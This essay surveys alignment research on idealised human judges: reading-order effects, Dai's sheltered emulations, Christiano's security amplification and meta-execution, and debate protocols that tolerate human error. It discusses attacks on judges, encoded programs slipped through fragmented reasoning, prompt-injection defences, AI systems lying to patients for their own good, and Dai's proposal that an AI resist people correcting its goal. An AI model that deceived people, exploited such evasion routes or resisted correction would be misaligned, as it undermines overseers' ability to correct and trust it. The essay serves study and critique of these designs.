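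Suppose the councillor's opinion starts at 0 on a scale from −2 (firmly for the rink) to +2 (firmly for the hospice). A book moves them two points towards its side if they are undecided or already agree with it. If they disagree, it moves them only half a point, because the other book has made them distrust its kind of argument.

| | Start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
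| Hospice book first | 0 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Rink book first | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |

Both verdicts are stable. A councillor at +1.5 who rereads the two books in either order stays above zero throughout, and one at −1.5 stays below zero, even though both know the same facts from the same books. Each can even know about the other version of the councillor, and will attribute that version's verdict to the bad luck of reading the wrong book first.

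If there were an independent fact about which option is better, at least one of the two verdicts would be a mistake, and the disagreement would be a reason to trust this judge less. For ordinary evidence, we can say exactly what has gone wrong. The probability of seeing two pieces of evidence is the same either way round:

P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* | *B*).

An ideal reasoner who reads two test reports ends up equally confident whichever report comes first, but a councillor's sense of what matters may depend on the order. If the two orders lead to different verdicts, and human endorsement defines a good answer, then neither verdict is a mistake unless the definition includes a way to choose between them.

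The simplest condition to add is a reading order, such as shortest book first. This produces a verdict, but a book's length is no reason to build a hospice. An adviser who chooses the order also determines the verdict, even though both books are honest.

Another possibility is to run the deliberation in every reading order and let the resulting judges vote. With two books the vote is a tie, and with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Someone also has to choose the voting rule.

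The definition could also require the judge to read everything before forming any opinion. In our example, the two books would then cancel out and leave the councillor at 0. But this rule would stop one book from changing how the judge reads the next, and learning to distrust a bad kind of argument may be the most useful thing the judge can get from a book.

The most defensible addition is probably to call an answer good only if the judge would endorse it after every permitted order. Both versions of the councillor would presumably refuse to spend the money on a gold statue of the mayor, so the definition still rules that out, but it leaves open the choice between the rink and the hospice. Carlsmith similarly accepts that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot, though hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Someone must still decide which orders to permit,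 since a single order that begins with a brainwashing text could disqualify every good answer.

Perhaps different orders would usually lead to the same conclusion, given enough time. Some people think it is rational to bet on this, because if deliberation doesn't converge, every result is as good as any other and nothing is lost. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disagreed. Someone with no firm views about the hospice has little to lose by deferring to a long deliberation, but someone already convinced could give up a cause they care about for a fairly arbitrary result.

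### Judges in familiar surroundings

Wei Dai proposed protecting the judge rather than expanding it into something like galaxy Joe. His idealised humans are computer emulations of people's brains, living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Nobody outside can manipulate them, and they don't suddenly face situations unlike anything they know. An AI's final goal would refer to what these people would conclude after reflection. Simulating them would take too much computation, so the AI would begin by learning from real people, treating what they say as evidence of what the emulated people would say.

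This is a version of the mixed view with an unusual safeguard. If the real people became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do from its final goal. Dai added that the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change that goal. This resistance would protect the goal from corrupted people, but it would also stop sensible people from correcting a bad description of the ideal judge.

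Dai wants the shelter because he suspects that human judgement, like a machine-learning system, works well only on cases similar to those that shaped it. He imagines a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He asks whether the player may switch the game off, and whether it matters if they save it first but never intend to resume it. He doubts that anyone's intuition is a reliable guide to such questions.

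One commenter saw the danger in reflection instead, arguing that it can convince people that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and that gut feeling is what stops them. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. Whoever describes the ideal judge must decide how much each can overrule the other.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that he would often trust real people in a situation more than sheltered people who think about it from afar. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but he quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself.

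Christiano replied that idealised people can choose any experience they believe would improve their views. Dai similarly said that they can seek out even something like waterboarding once they have worked out how to do so safely, while real people have to face strange situations whether or not they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew his claim. The shelter was meant to let the judge decide when to have such experiences, but he had thought it was meant to keep them away from the judge.

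The reply answers the objection as Shah first put it, but it depends on which experiences the judge chooses. Hitchens didn't know how much waterboarding would teach him until he tried it. Shah also said that an idealised person might well choose not to be waterboarded, even though the experience matters for deciding how to treat others. Christiano himself mentioned a related worry of Dai's, that a selfish judge might look after their idealised self instead of the real person whose values they are meant to work out. Judges who decide when they are ready for each experience also decide the order, and a change of order was enough to reverse the councillor's verdict.

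Another commenter pointed out that the sheltered people would in practice be imperfect predictions of real people and might stay sane for only an hour. Outside their shelter, they could be worse judges than the people they imitate.

### Small steps, each approved by the last

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, apparently Christiano, agrees that ideal judgement doesn't really work as a definition of what is good but calls it a useful heuristic. The commenter recommends "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". People who are busy fending off catastrophe or fighting each other are in a bad position to work out what is good. They could first remove those pressures, then let the calmer people who result choose the next improvement.

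This avoids the leap to galaxy Joe. Today's minister can judge whether a minister with a free month would think more clearly, which is much easier than judging a mind the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith finds the approach reasonable. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere in space and time and never gets tired, but is hardly any smarter than he is. He trusts this ghost because he understands it. When he imagines the ghost building a civilisation of copies and new minds, he trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

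Someone can approve each step without approving of the overall change. The minister who cared 1% less about elderly patients after every conversation saw no harm in any single conversation. Small risks also add up. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that no later step corrects, the chance of avoiding such mistakes is about 90% over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. A developer could also ask the original person to approve the final result, but this helps only while that person can understand it.

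According to the comment, once people have used the method to fix the most obvious and urgent problems, they still have to decide which kinds of idealisation are best, and eventually what is good. Even the steps that look easy involve values. If a divided council first votes to have its best-informed members brief the others, those members will influence every later vote. Similarly, an early step that makes a person calmer can also weaken their anger about an injustice, which then has less influence on the next step.

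Small steps are therefore most useful to a developer when they are few and reversible. Giving the minister a month to think and an independent statistician would improve the minister's judgement on almost any view of what makes a policy good, but the case for a hundredth improvement depends on the values of whoever approved the ninety-ninth.

### Limits that the ideal judge cannot lift

Some requirements could stay fixed whatever the ideal judge wants. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train AI systems for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They borrow the structure from constrained optimisation:

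maximise competence(*a*), subject to *a* being accurate, honest and lawful.

A dishonest answer is unacceptable however much good it would do. If no useful answer meets all the limits, the system can always refuse.

Kazeev and Phan contrast this with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim for what humanity would collectively want if people knew more and thought faster. If a system built on that proposal concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some well-meant deception, it would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan think a system could realistically come to favour such deception. People often overestimate their abilities and prospects, which helps to keep them motivated, and patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it. A system rewarded only for outcomes could learn to lie to patients for their own good.

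Fixed limits also help in the case of the ideal judge who endorsed a misleading chart to get a life-saving policy past a stubborn minister. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty forbids strategic omissions made to win approval, so the chart is unacceptable even if the judge endorses it. But the ideal judge's endorsement is then no longer enough to make an answer acceptable, which gives up part of the definitional reading.

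Kazeev and Phan give two justifications for the limits. The first is that they express what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to encounter. This appeals to reflective endorsement, so it can't explain why the limits should hold if more reflection turned people against them. The second is that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help almost any set of goals to succeed. That is a good general reason for honesty, but the limit makes a difference only in the unusual cases where a lie would help. A developer could answer that no AI system should decide for itself which cases are unusual, because a system that gains from lying would classify too many cases that way. I would rest the case for fixed limits on that answer because it needs no theory of ideal judgement.

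Critics may also say that the limits are just the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the limits comes from some tradition, but reply that people can check each limit against something other than approval. People can compare a factual claim with reality, and a system's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. This works well for facts but less well for honesty, because Kazeev and Phan let a system choose its framing and emphasis, and someone has to judge when emphasis becomes a misleading omission. They also accept that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. Their assistant may write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

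Kazeev and Phan intend the limits to leave most questions of value open, and they do. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to present the range of reasonable views where people disagree about which outcome matters, such as whether a school should raise earnings or strengthen civic life. The choice between the rink and the hospice is of this kind. An adviser who gives the councillor both books, with the hospice book on top, has said nothing false, left nothing out and broken no law.

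## Splitting questions to protect the judge

A book can change how the councillor reads the next one only because the councillor reads whole books. In 2016 Christiano proposed that judges see only small fragments of what they judge. He wanted a process that is hard to manipulate, rather than a requirement that nobody has manipulated the ideal judge.

He called the goal *security amplification*. A judge's security is the difficulty of finding an input that makes the judge behave badly. To amplify it, developers combine many copies of a judge into a group that is much harder to attack than any one copy. They then distil the group into one fast model, make copies of that model, and repeat. Each round should multiply the attacker's work. If a harmful input takes one day to find at first and each round makes the search ten times longer, the search would take a million days after six rounds.

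The method can remove only weaknesses that come from the human judge, and training may introduce others. The method also needs a fairly secure judge to begin with, because a group can't make up for members who fail on ordinary questions.

Christiano admits that "behaves badly" is vague. In later work he calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes a copy stop cooperating with whoever asked the question, for example by lying or ignoring instructions. People can often recognise this without knowing the right verdict, so the definition largely avoids the circularity of defining manipulation as getting a judge to endorse a bad answer. But it is also narrower. A councillor won over by the hospice book still answers honestly, so the book isn't an attack, even if it has changed what the councillor cares about.

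### Meta-execution, step by step

In Christiano's method, *meta-execution*, copies of the judge exchange short messages that contain pointers to other messages or other copies, like the pointers Ought's workers used. A copy can follow a pointer such as [memo] to see a little more, create a new copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by writing its own reply.

Suppose copies of the health minister have to judge the adviser's memo about sending heart patients home early.

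1. The first copy sees only "Should hospitals do what [memo] recommends?"
2. They ask a second copy, "What does [memo] claim about deaths?"
3. The second copy sees the memo as a list of pointers to its sections and asks other copies about each one. Those copies see lists of sentences and pass them on in turn.
4. At the bottom, a copy sees one word, such as "fell", and answers questions about it.
5. Another copy uses these replies to build a message such as "the claim that [quantity] [changed] during [period]".
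6. The first copy asks whether [recommendation] follows from [claim 1] and [claim 2], asks what the memo might have left out, and writes a reply.

Nobody reads the memo as a whole. In the HCH tree, by contrast, Hugh reads the full question before he splits it.

What each copy sees depends partly on the memo and partly on how other copies pass it on. The adviser controls only the memo, and the copies try not to mislead the next reader. An attacker therefore has to write a memo that still does harm after the copies have split it up and rephrased it.

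The system also keeps a fresh version of every copy, so after a copy answers a question, other copies can consult either the version who remembers the question or the one who never saw it. The councillor's copies could then give each book to someone who hasn't read the other, so the reading order no longer affects either reader. But if one reader learns from their book to distrust a bad kind of argument, the other will learn this only if someone puts it in a message.

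### Measuring the complexity of a question

The method protects the judge if harmful questions are complex and the group can break every question into simple ones. To make this precise, Christiano imagines asking a careful person to pick a question at random, using any strategies they like. Let µ(*Q*) be the probability that they pick *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up about once in a million picks has a complexity of 20 bits, and a question with one more bit is half as likely to come up.

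Half the time, the person picks a larger question at random, imagines splitting it into *N* parts and chooses one of the parts. They reach the part *Q′* by way of a particular larger question *Qᵢ* with probability ½ × µ(*Qᵢ*) × 1/*N*. Adding up all the larger questions that could lead to *Q′* gives

µ(*Q′*) > Σµ(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*.

The person's other strategies can only make *Q′* more likely.

Suppose *N* = 16, so 2*N* = 32 = 2⁵, and every larger question has a complexity of 40. If 64 of them could produce the same part, their probabilities add up to 2⁶ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻³⁴. Dividing by 2⁵ gives 2⁻³⁹, so the part's complexity is below 39.

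| Larger questions that could produce the part | The part's complexity is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 16 | 41 |
| 64 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 35 |

If a part could come from only 16 larger questions, the bound shows no reduction, although the part might still be simpler than 40 for some other reason. To guarantee a reduction, a part has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. "When did [a] happen?" does this well because it could come from asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu, or many other questions. A part that quotes the memo's most unusual sentence probably fits only one larger question.

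Christiano wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use" and expected someone to find a better one.

### What the argument needs

Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one judge, and *k*⁰ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further. The hope is that *k*ᴬ > *k*⁰, so that the group can break every dangerous question into safe ones. The argument needs five things:

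1. **A procedure for splitting questions.** Meta-execution is a candidate, but whether it can handle hard questions is unproved.
2. **A suitable measure of complexity.** Christiano offers *k* as a placeholder.
3. **A proof that every question above *k*⁰ splits into strictly simpler parts.** The bound proves this only for parts that could have come from enough larger questions.
4. **Evidence that every question below *k*⁰ is safe.** This is unproved, though people could test it.
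5. **A proof that a group of cooperative judges is itself cooperative.** This is unproved, and Christiano calls it an important open question.

For the fourth, he proposes deliberately searching for attacks, which he expects would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as picking questions at random. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce two million. He therefore thinks it is feasible to test whether 100 million random questions include an attack, and he would be surprised if they included one that worked on a careful, well-briefed judge.

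An attacker can choose any question, but the search will probably find it if its complexity is low. A particular question of complexity 25 has about a 95% chance of coming up at least once in 100 million picks. For one of complexity 40, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, which corresponds to about 100 bits. He doesn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

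If each split saves one bit, getting from 40 bits to 25 takes 15 rounds, and with 16 parts per question the last round has 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸, parts. If each split saves five bits, it takes three rounds, and the last has 4,096 parts. Training a fast model after every round avoids running the whole tree, but developers then need to know that the model behaves like the group it imitates.

A search that tests people provides little evidence about such a model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a stricter rule for studying models, used by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded. Under this rule, researchers should never assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles what they have observed, even when it has done well on 100 random inputs. A hundred million inputs would be far better, but they would still be only a sample.

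### A harmful phrase and a broken intuition

One of Christiano's test cases is a judge who fails badly when they see, or even think of, a particular phrase. Nobody knows what the phrase is, so nobody can blacklist it.

Under meta-execution, a sentence containing the phrase reaches the judge as a list of pointers. Different copies handle each word, and others work with descriptions such as "the assertion that [x] has property [y]". A copy might still write the phrase by accident, but copies can vary their wording at random so that the attacker can't steer them to it. If a message has five places with ten equally good wordings each, any exact version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in one message and about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000. Running the whole process three times and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 0.03%, if the runs fail independently.

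If a common phrase could compromise the judge, it would come up all the time, whatever the copies did. Christiano answers that such a judge wasn't secure enough to start with.

Splitting a question doesn't help if the weakness lies in an intuition. People answer some questions in 20 seconds without being able to explain their answers, and a few of these intuitions may be badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about torture and simulations and then gives an irrational reply. An attacker could build a case that depends on that reaction.

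He suggests asking about variants with different details, looking for reasons the intuition might be unreliable, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. If the minister approves a policy after seeing a photograph of one suffering patient, copies could see different patients, or only a table of figures. A reaction that disappears when the patient's age changes probably shouldn't decide the matter.

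A reaction could also persist through every variation of the question. Christiano says it is then unclear what would justify calling it a vulnerability, and he similarly doubts that an argument which holds up under every review is unreasonable. His tests treat intuition as fallible evidence, but this conclusion is easier to accept if human endorsement defines what is good. If endorsement is only evidence, every version of the question might trigger the same mistake. For example, if people consistently care too little about patients who die at home, changing the patients' names and ages won't reveal it.

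### Skills that do not split

Some skills, such as translation in Wei Dai's example, work only on whole inputs. A translator who reads a French sentence may know at once how to put it into English without being able to explain how. If each copy sees only a few words, none can use that skill.

Christiano proposes to split the task anyway and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds of splitting, the judge may know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls this judge an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

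The loss is tolerable if enough of these judges, working together, can work out almost anything by reasoning. They could learn French from books or ask a translator. Developers could also replace the judge with a table of a billion human answers, which would be much easier to inspect than a mind. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works well, would use a simple core of reasoning that people understand.

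Dai objected that understanding what someone wants may be like translation. People often notice that a request is ambiguous only because they know the language and the person well. Helping someone without taking control from them also depends on judgement most people can't put into words. A judge who learned these things only in fragments would take requests too literally. Learning them from outside experts doesn't remove the danger, since long conversations might corrupt the expert and short ones might leave out what matters.

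The restricted judge's loss of knowledge is a serious problem for anyone who defines a good answer by that judge's verdict. The case for trusting Hugh on reflection rests on what he knows and cares about, so a judge who has lost much of that knowledge needs a new defence. If the verdict is instead treated as evidence of a good answer, the developer can ask whether the protection is worth the lost skill, and the answer may differ between a legal contract and a love poem.

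### Cooperative copies in an uncooperative group

A group of copies can go wrong even if none of them misbehaves. Suppose one copy asks, "What does the user want?", and another then asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions seem innocent, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the second copy looks for the best way to pursue the wrong goal, which might include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano preferred to ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" A sensible answer could be to check with the user first. So besides having good intentions, the copies have to understand which kinds of question are dangerous.

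One critic found a more general problem. A group that can usefully answer all kinds of questions can probably carry out any computation, so an attacker could send it an encoded program, and the copies might run it one small step at a time. One copy compares two numbers, another writes down a symbol, and none sees anything harmful. Hackers already control ordinary programs in a similar way, by stringing together fragments of the programs' own code. Splitting the message into small fragments makes the attack harder to notice, because a copy who saw the whole message might recognise it as a program and refuse to run it.

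Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that he still thought the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He had spent part of a summer trying the method and became more optimistic about splitting decisions, though he was unsure whether it was practical. He suggested an experiment that needs no advanced AI, in which people make decisions by meta-execution while an adversary tries to force one of them to encounter a particular idea. Years later, a reader searched the forum where he had published the proposal and found only one passing mention of it in the previous three years.

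Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he can't see any concrete version of amplification in which all the parts work at once. Christiano's replies seem to him to solve one difficulty by making others worse. In meta-execution, for example, smaller fragments protect the judge from harmful messages, but they also remove skills and hide attacks spread across many fragments.

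Evan Hubinger doubted that judges limited to small fragments could compete with other AI systems, and preferred to let the group check its own work. In Christiano's version of this idea, the group looks for the best argument that a record of its reasoning contains a problem, then decides whether the argument is convincing. It runs this check three times and withholds the answer if a majority finds a problem. If a computation goes wrong by chance with probability ε and the check needs *c* times as much computation, a bad answer gets through with probability on the order of *c*²ε². For ε = 10⁻⁶ and *c* = 10, that is 10⁻¹⁰. This estimate applies to random failures; to catch a deliberate attack, the checkers would have to know whatever the attacker knows.

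### Knowing what the adviser knows

Christiano tried to define this condition, which he called *ascription universality*, in *Towards formalizing universality* in 2019. Roughly, an amplified judge has this property if it knows everything that the system it is judging knows.

An AI adviser may not report everything it knows, so the definition covers any belief that someone could reasonably ascribe to it. A chess program never states that a pawn is valuable, but one can infer the belief from its moves. An ascription isn't reasonable if the person making it has to work out the answer themselves. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

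It is harder to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Christiano does it by asking whom we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the judge's and E₂ for those we ascribe to the adviser. The judge *dominates* the adviser if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

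Suppose we learn that the judge expects 300 more deaths a year under the hospital policy and that the adviser's calculations imply 200 fewer. If the judge dominates, we must expect 300 more, whatever else we learn about the two sets of beliefs.

No judge can dominate every possible system, since a more complex system might always know more. Christiano therefore lets the judge grow with the system it judges, and hopes that giving the judge a constant multiple of the system's resources would be enough.

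If endorsement is evidence, universality would remove an important reason to distrust it. An adviser that knows about the deaths at home couldn't gain by leaving them out, because the judge would know about them too. A human editor can't search every book to catch an AI copying passages from an obscure novel, but a universal judge would know about the copying because the AI does.

For the definitional reading, universality is a weaker requirement than full information, because the ideal judge needs to know only what the author of the answer knows. But the condition covers only beliefs, so two councillors who both know everything the adviser knows could still disagree about the rink and the hospice.

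The formula also defines "better informed" by what *we* would trust, so it relies on endorsement again. We might trust a judge whose arguments are convincing but invalid. Christiano would prefer a definition based on justified belief, but points out that philosophers have long worked on similar problems without a result he could use. He accepts the subjective version because, if it holds, we have no particular reason to expect an adviser's trick to succeed. That is some reassurance, though it depends on how good our judgement is.

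Universality also conflicts with the restricted judge. To be universal from our point of view, a judge has to know every fact we know, but meta-execution works by removing knowledge. Christiano suggests judging universality from a similarly restricted point of view, but grants that deciding whether that view is good enough risks assuming the conclusion. One reader objected that, by default, you should distrust a point of view with less knowledge than your own. Christiano replied with the example of learning that you would expect an AI system to be safe if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly happy to learn this, even though the system might cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have predicted.

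Hubinger describes a gap in the definition in *nuances with ascription universality*. Suppose training reveals that charts without deaths at home win approval, but gives the adviser only a habit of showing such charts. The adviser may then have no belief about the missing deaths for the judge to match, so the judge must also know what training revealed. Irving has called a similar condition "belief closure".

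### Protecting actions

Some recent security work divides AI systems in a way that resembles meta-execution, but with the narrower aim of stopping harmful text from causing harmful actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design called Trinity, in which a planner reads untrusted emails, documents and web pages and can propose actions but not carry them out. A worker carries out authorised actions but sees only labelled summaries of that text or fields extracted from it. The design allows for the planner being misled by an email, because its security depends on a separate control that checks every action and doesn't require a model to notice the attack.

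*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives a proof for a related design. Every piece of information has a trust level that depends on its source, regardless of its content. When the system combines several pieces, the result takes the lowest level among them, and no intermediate step can raise it. There are only a few levels, so a computer can check every combination. The proof shows that untrusted input can't authorise an action or change which operation the system performs.

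Security amplification has the harder aim of keeping the judgement itself sound. Every judge has to take in the answer, even if only in fragments. Under the lowest-level rule, a verdict on the adviser's memo can be no more trusted than the memo, however many copies helped to produce the verdict. The rule can stop the verdict from automatically changing a hospital's discharge policy, but the minister still has to decide whether to believe it.

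## Estimating the ideal verdict from fallible judges

A minister who treats the copies' verdict on the adviser's memo as evidence needs to know how often and in what way such verdicts are wrong. A majority vote among several judges removes most random mistakes. But extra judges don't help if they all make the same mistake, just as repeated reviews don't help the roulette player.

### Letting a critic overwrite some verdicts

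Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a way to use human verdicts when some are systematically wrong and nobody knows which. He models a person as an *oracle*, a device that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect:

H : X → ΔY.

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Distributions are used because the same person might answer "yes" on some days and "no" on others. A procedure M consults H. M could be a complete debate, in which the debaters make every possible argument and people judge every branch. That would take far too much work, so an actual debate follows only one branch and is meant to reach the same result.

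Irving then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions:

Pr[H(*x*) is wrong] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from µ.

The distribution µ states how often each question comes up.

In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Irving also lets Bob choose a rule R that marks certain questions. Whenever the judge answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace that answer with any answer he likes. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from µ.

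Letting Bob add errors protects the debate from the judge's real ones, because those also cover at most a fraction ε of the questions and so are one of the sets that Bob could have marked. If Alice's conclusion survives any set that Bob could mark, it also survives the real errors. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust in this way. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters, since Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

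Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on a majority vote over 1,000 equally weighted questions, and the judge answers "yes" to 700 of them. If ε is 10% of these questions, Bob can rewrite 100 answers. That leaves 600 in favour, so Alice still wins. Bob would need 200 rewrites to force a tie. If the conclusion depends on a single question, one rewrite is enough to defeat her.

Having many questions doesn't make an argument robust. If a proof has 1,000 steps and fails when any step is wrong, Bob also needs only one rewrite. Some true statements therefore lose under this rule because every argument for them is fragile.

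Bob has to decide what to mark without contradicting himself from one question to the next, and R is far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. During the debate, Cliff says whether he would reject a given question, and he is reset to his saved state each time. Researchers can draw questions from µ to check that he doesn't reject too many. If he rejects none of 3,000, for example, his rejection rate is probably below 0.1%. But Cliff must have worked out much of the debate before it begins, which is a difficulty for this approach.

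*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a related requirement into a complete debate protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further.

In their example, a claim is true if most published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, but the claim is false. Then she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing one she is wrong about. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol makes Alice lose for relying on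 a fragile argument.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If ρ is at most 4 at each of *d* levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4^*d*. With three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. Each repetition ends with one question to a human. If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 questions.

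### Ordinary questions and the questions a debate asks

Irving warns that his rule is misleading until someone specifies µ, which could describe either the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters put to them. These two sets of questions may have very little in common.

Suppose there are a million ordinary questions, all equally likely, and people are wrong on 0.1% of them, or 1,000 questions. A debate that drew 200 questions at random would include one that people get wrong only about one time in five. But debaters don't draw questions at random. As in the search for the most persuasive answer, training rewards whatever wins, and a dishonest debater wins where people are wrong. All 200 questions could therefore come from the 1,000, and people would be wrong on every question in the debate even though they are right on 99.9% of ordinary questions.

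Either choice of µ causes a problem for the overwrite rule. If µ describes ordinary questions, Bob may mark 1,000 of them, which is enough to overwrite every answer in a 200-question argument, so Alice can't win with that argument even when she is right. If µ covers only the 200 questions in this debate, 0.1% of them is less than one question, so Bob can't overwrite any. Alice can then win, but the rule protects the result only if people are right on all 200, and the figure for ordinary questions gives no reason to believe they are.

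Wei Dai made a similar point in a comment, using an imaginary oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, and Bob can overwrite them all. This assumes that Bob chooses R after learning what the debate is about, as he does in the version with Cliff.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when any ε-fraction of the answers it uses change. With ε at 10%, a 200-question procedure must give the same result when any 20 answers change. A checker can then test a random sample of the answers, because someone who falsifies more than 10% of them has less than a 1% chance of escaping 44 random checks.

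Chen and colleagues think it natural to require that a few wrong answers not reverse the result when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a result so easily reversed doesn't mean much. They suggest making procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods work for careless mistakes but not for errors that everyone shares.

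Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may never know the distribution of ordinary questions. They still have to assume that people answer the debaters' questions well. The questions also change as the debaters learn, so developers need to keep checking.

### Measuring errors without an answer key

Dai's other objection was that nobody can measure ε for many of the questions that matter, because there are no true answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that developers have roughly two options. For some questions, they can spend more to get more accurate answers, for instance from a team with greater expertise and more time, and compare ordinary judges' answers with those. This also requires knowing µ, which he grants is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admits that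 this "isn't amazing".

The comparison with experts is useful but tends to underestimate ε, because it can't detect errors that the experts share. Suppose the experts correct ordinary judges on 3% of questions, and both groups are wrong in the same way on another 2%. The comparison gives an ε of 3%, when the true figure is 5%. Choosing the largest ε that is practical for the work may give a developer less protection than they need.

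Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where this number would enter an argument that a particular AI system is safe. Debates during training are too numerous for people to judge, so a model S imitates the human judge H. A developer has to show that S rarely differs from H and that H rarely differs from the truth:

Pr[S is wrong] ≤ Pr[S differs from H] + Pr[H is wrong].

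If those two figures are 2% and 3%, S is wrong at most 5% of the time on those questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but the results might not apply to questions without known answers. On those questions, developers can look for familiar biases but may miss others. Nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people usually misjudge.

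All of these proposals require a definition of "wrong". If a judge's verdict *defined* the right answer, ε would be zero and Bob would have no errors to imitate. H is wrong when it differs from the truth, on the evidential reading, or from what the ideal judge would say, on the mixed view. Comparing ordinary judges with a better-equipped team is therefore a natural way to estimate ε on the mixed view.

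In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that formal work on debate usually treats human judgements "as defining what is correct". Li and colleagues do this at the bottom of their tree, where Alice wins if her answer matches the human's. Their proof shows that a claim can't survive for long if it contradicts what follows from human judgements, but it doesn't protect against errors in those judgements.

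Zhang and colleagues instead give every statement a truth value that neither the person nor the AI system can look up, and they assume the person can make mistakes while checking. In their example, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule and rejects the schedule at the first conflict. More checks make a bad schedule less likely to pass but also increase the risk of rejecting a good one. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks, a good schedule passes 20 checks only about 67% of the time.

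Their model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements. For the ice rink and the hospice, someone would have to specify an ideal judge before calling a councillor's verdict wrong, and that judge might reach different verdicts depending on the reading order. ε would then depend on which verdict that person chose.

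### Correcting for what the judge believed

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's proposal, thought it needed a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their abilities, and those mistakes may be fairly random, while manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. Representing human error with a single number ε leaves out this information.

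Developers can use even a mistaken verdict if they know what the judge believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding it and gave it a good rating. Under ordinary training, that rating would count as evidence that people like hands in front of balls. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can infer instead that they like hands that grasp balls.

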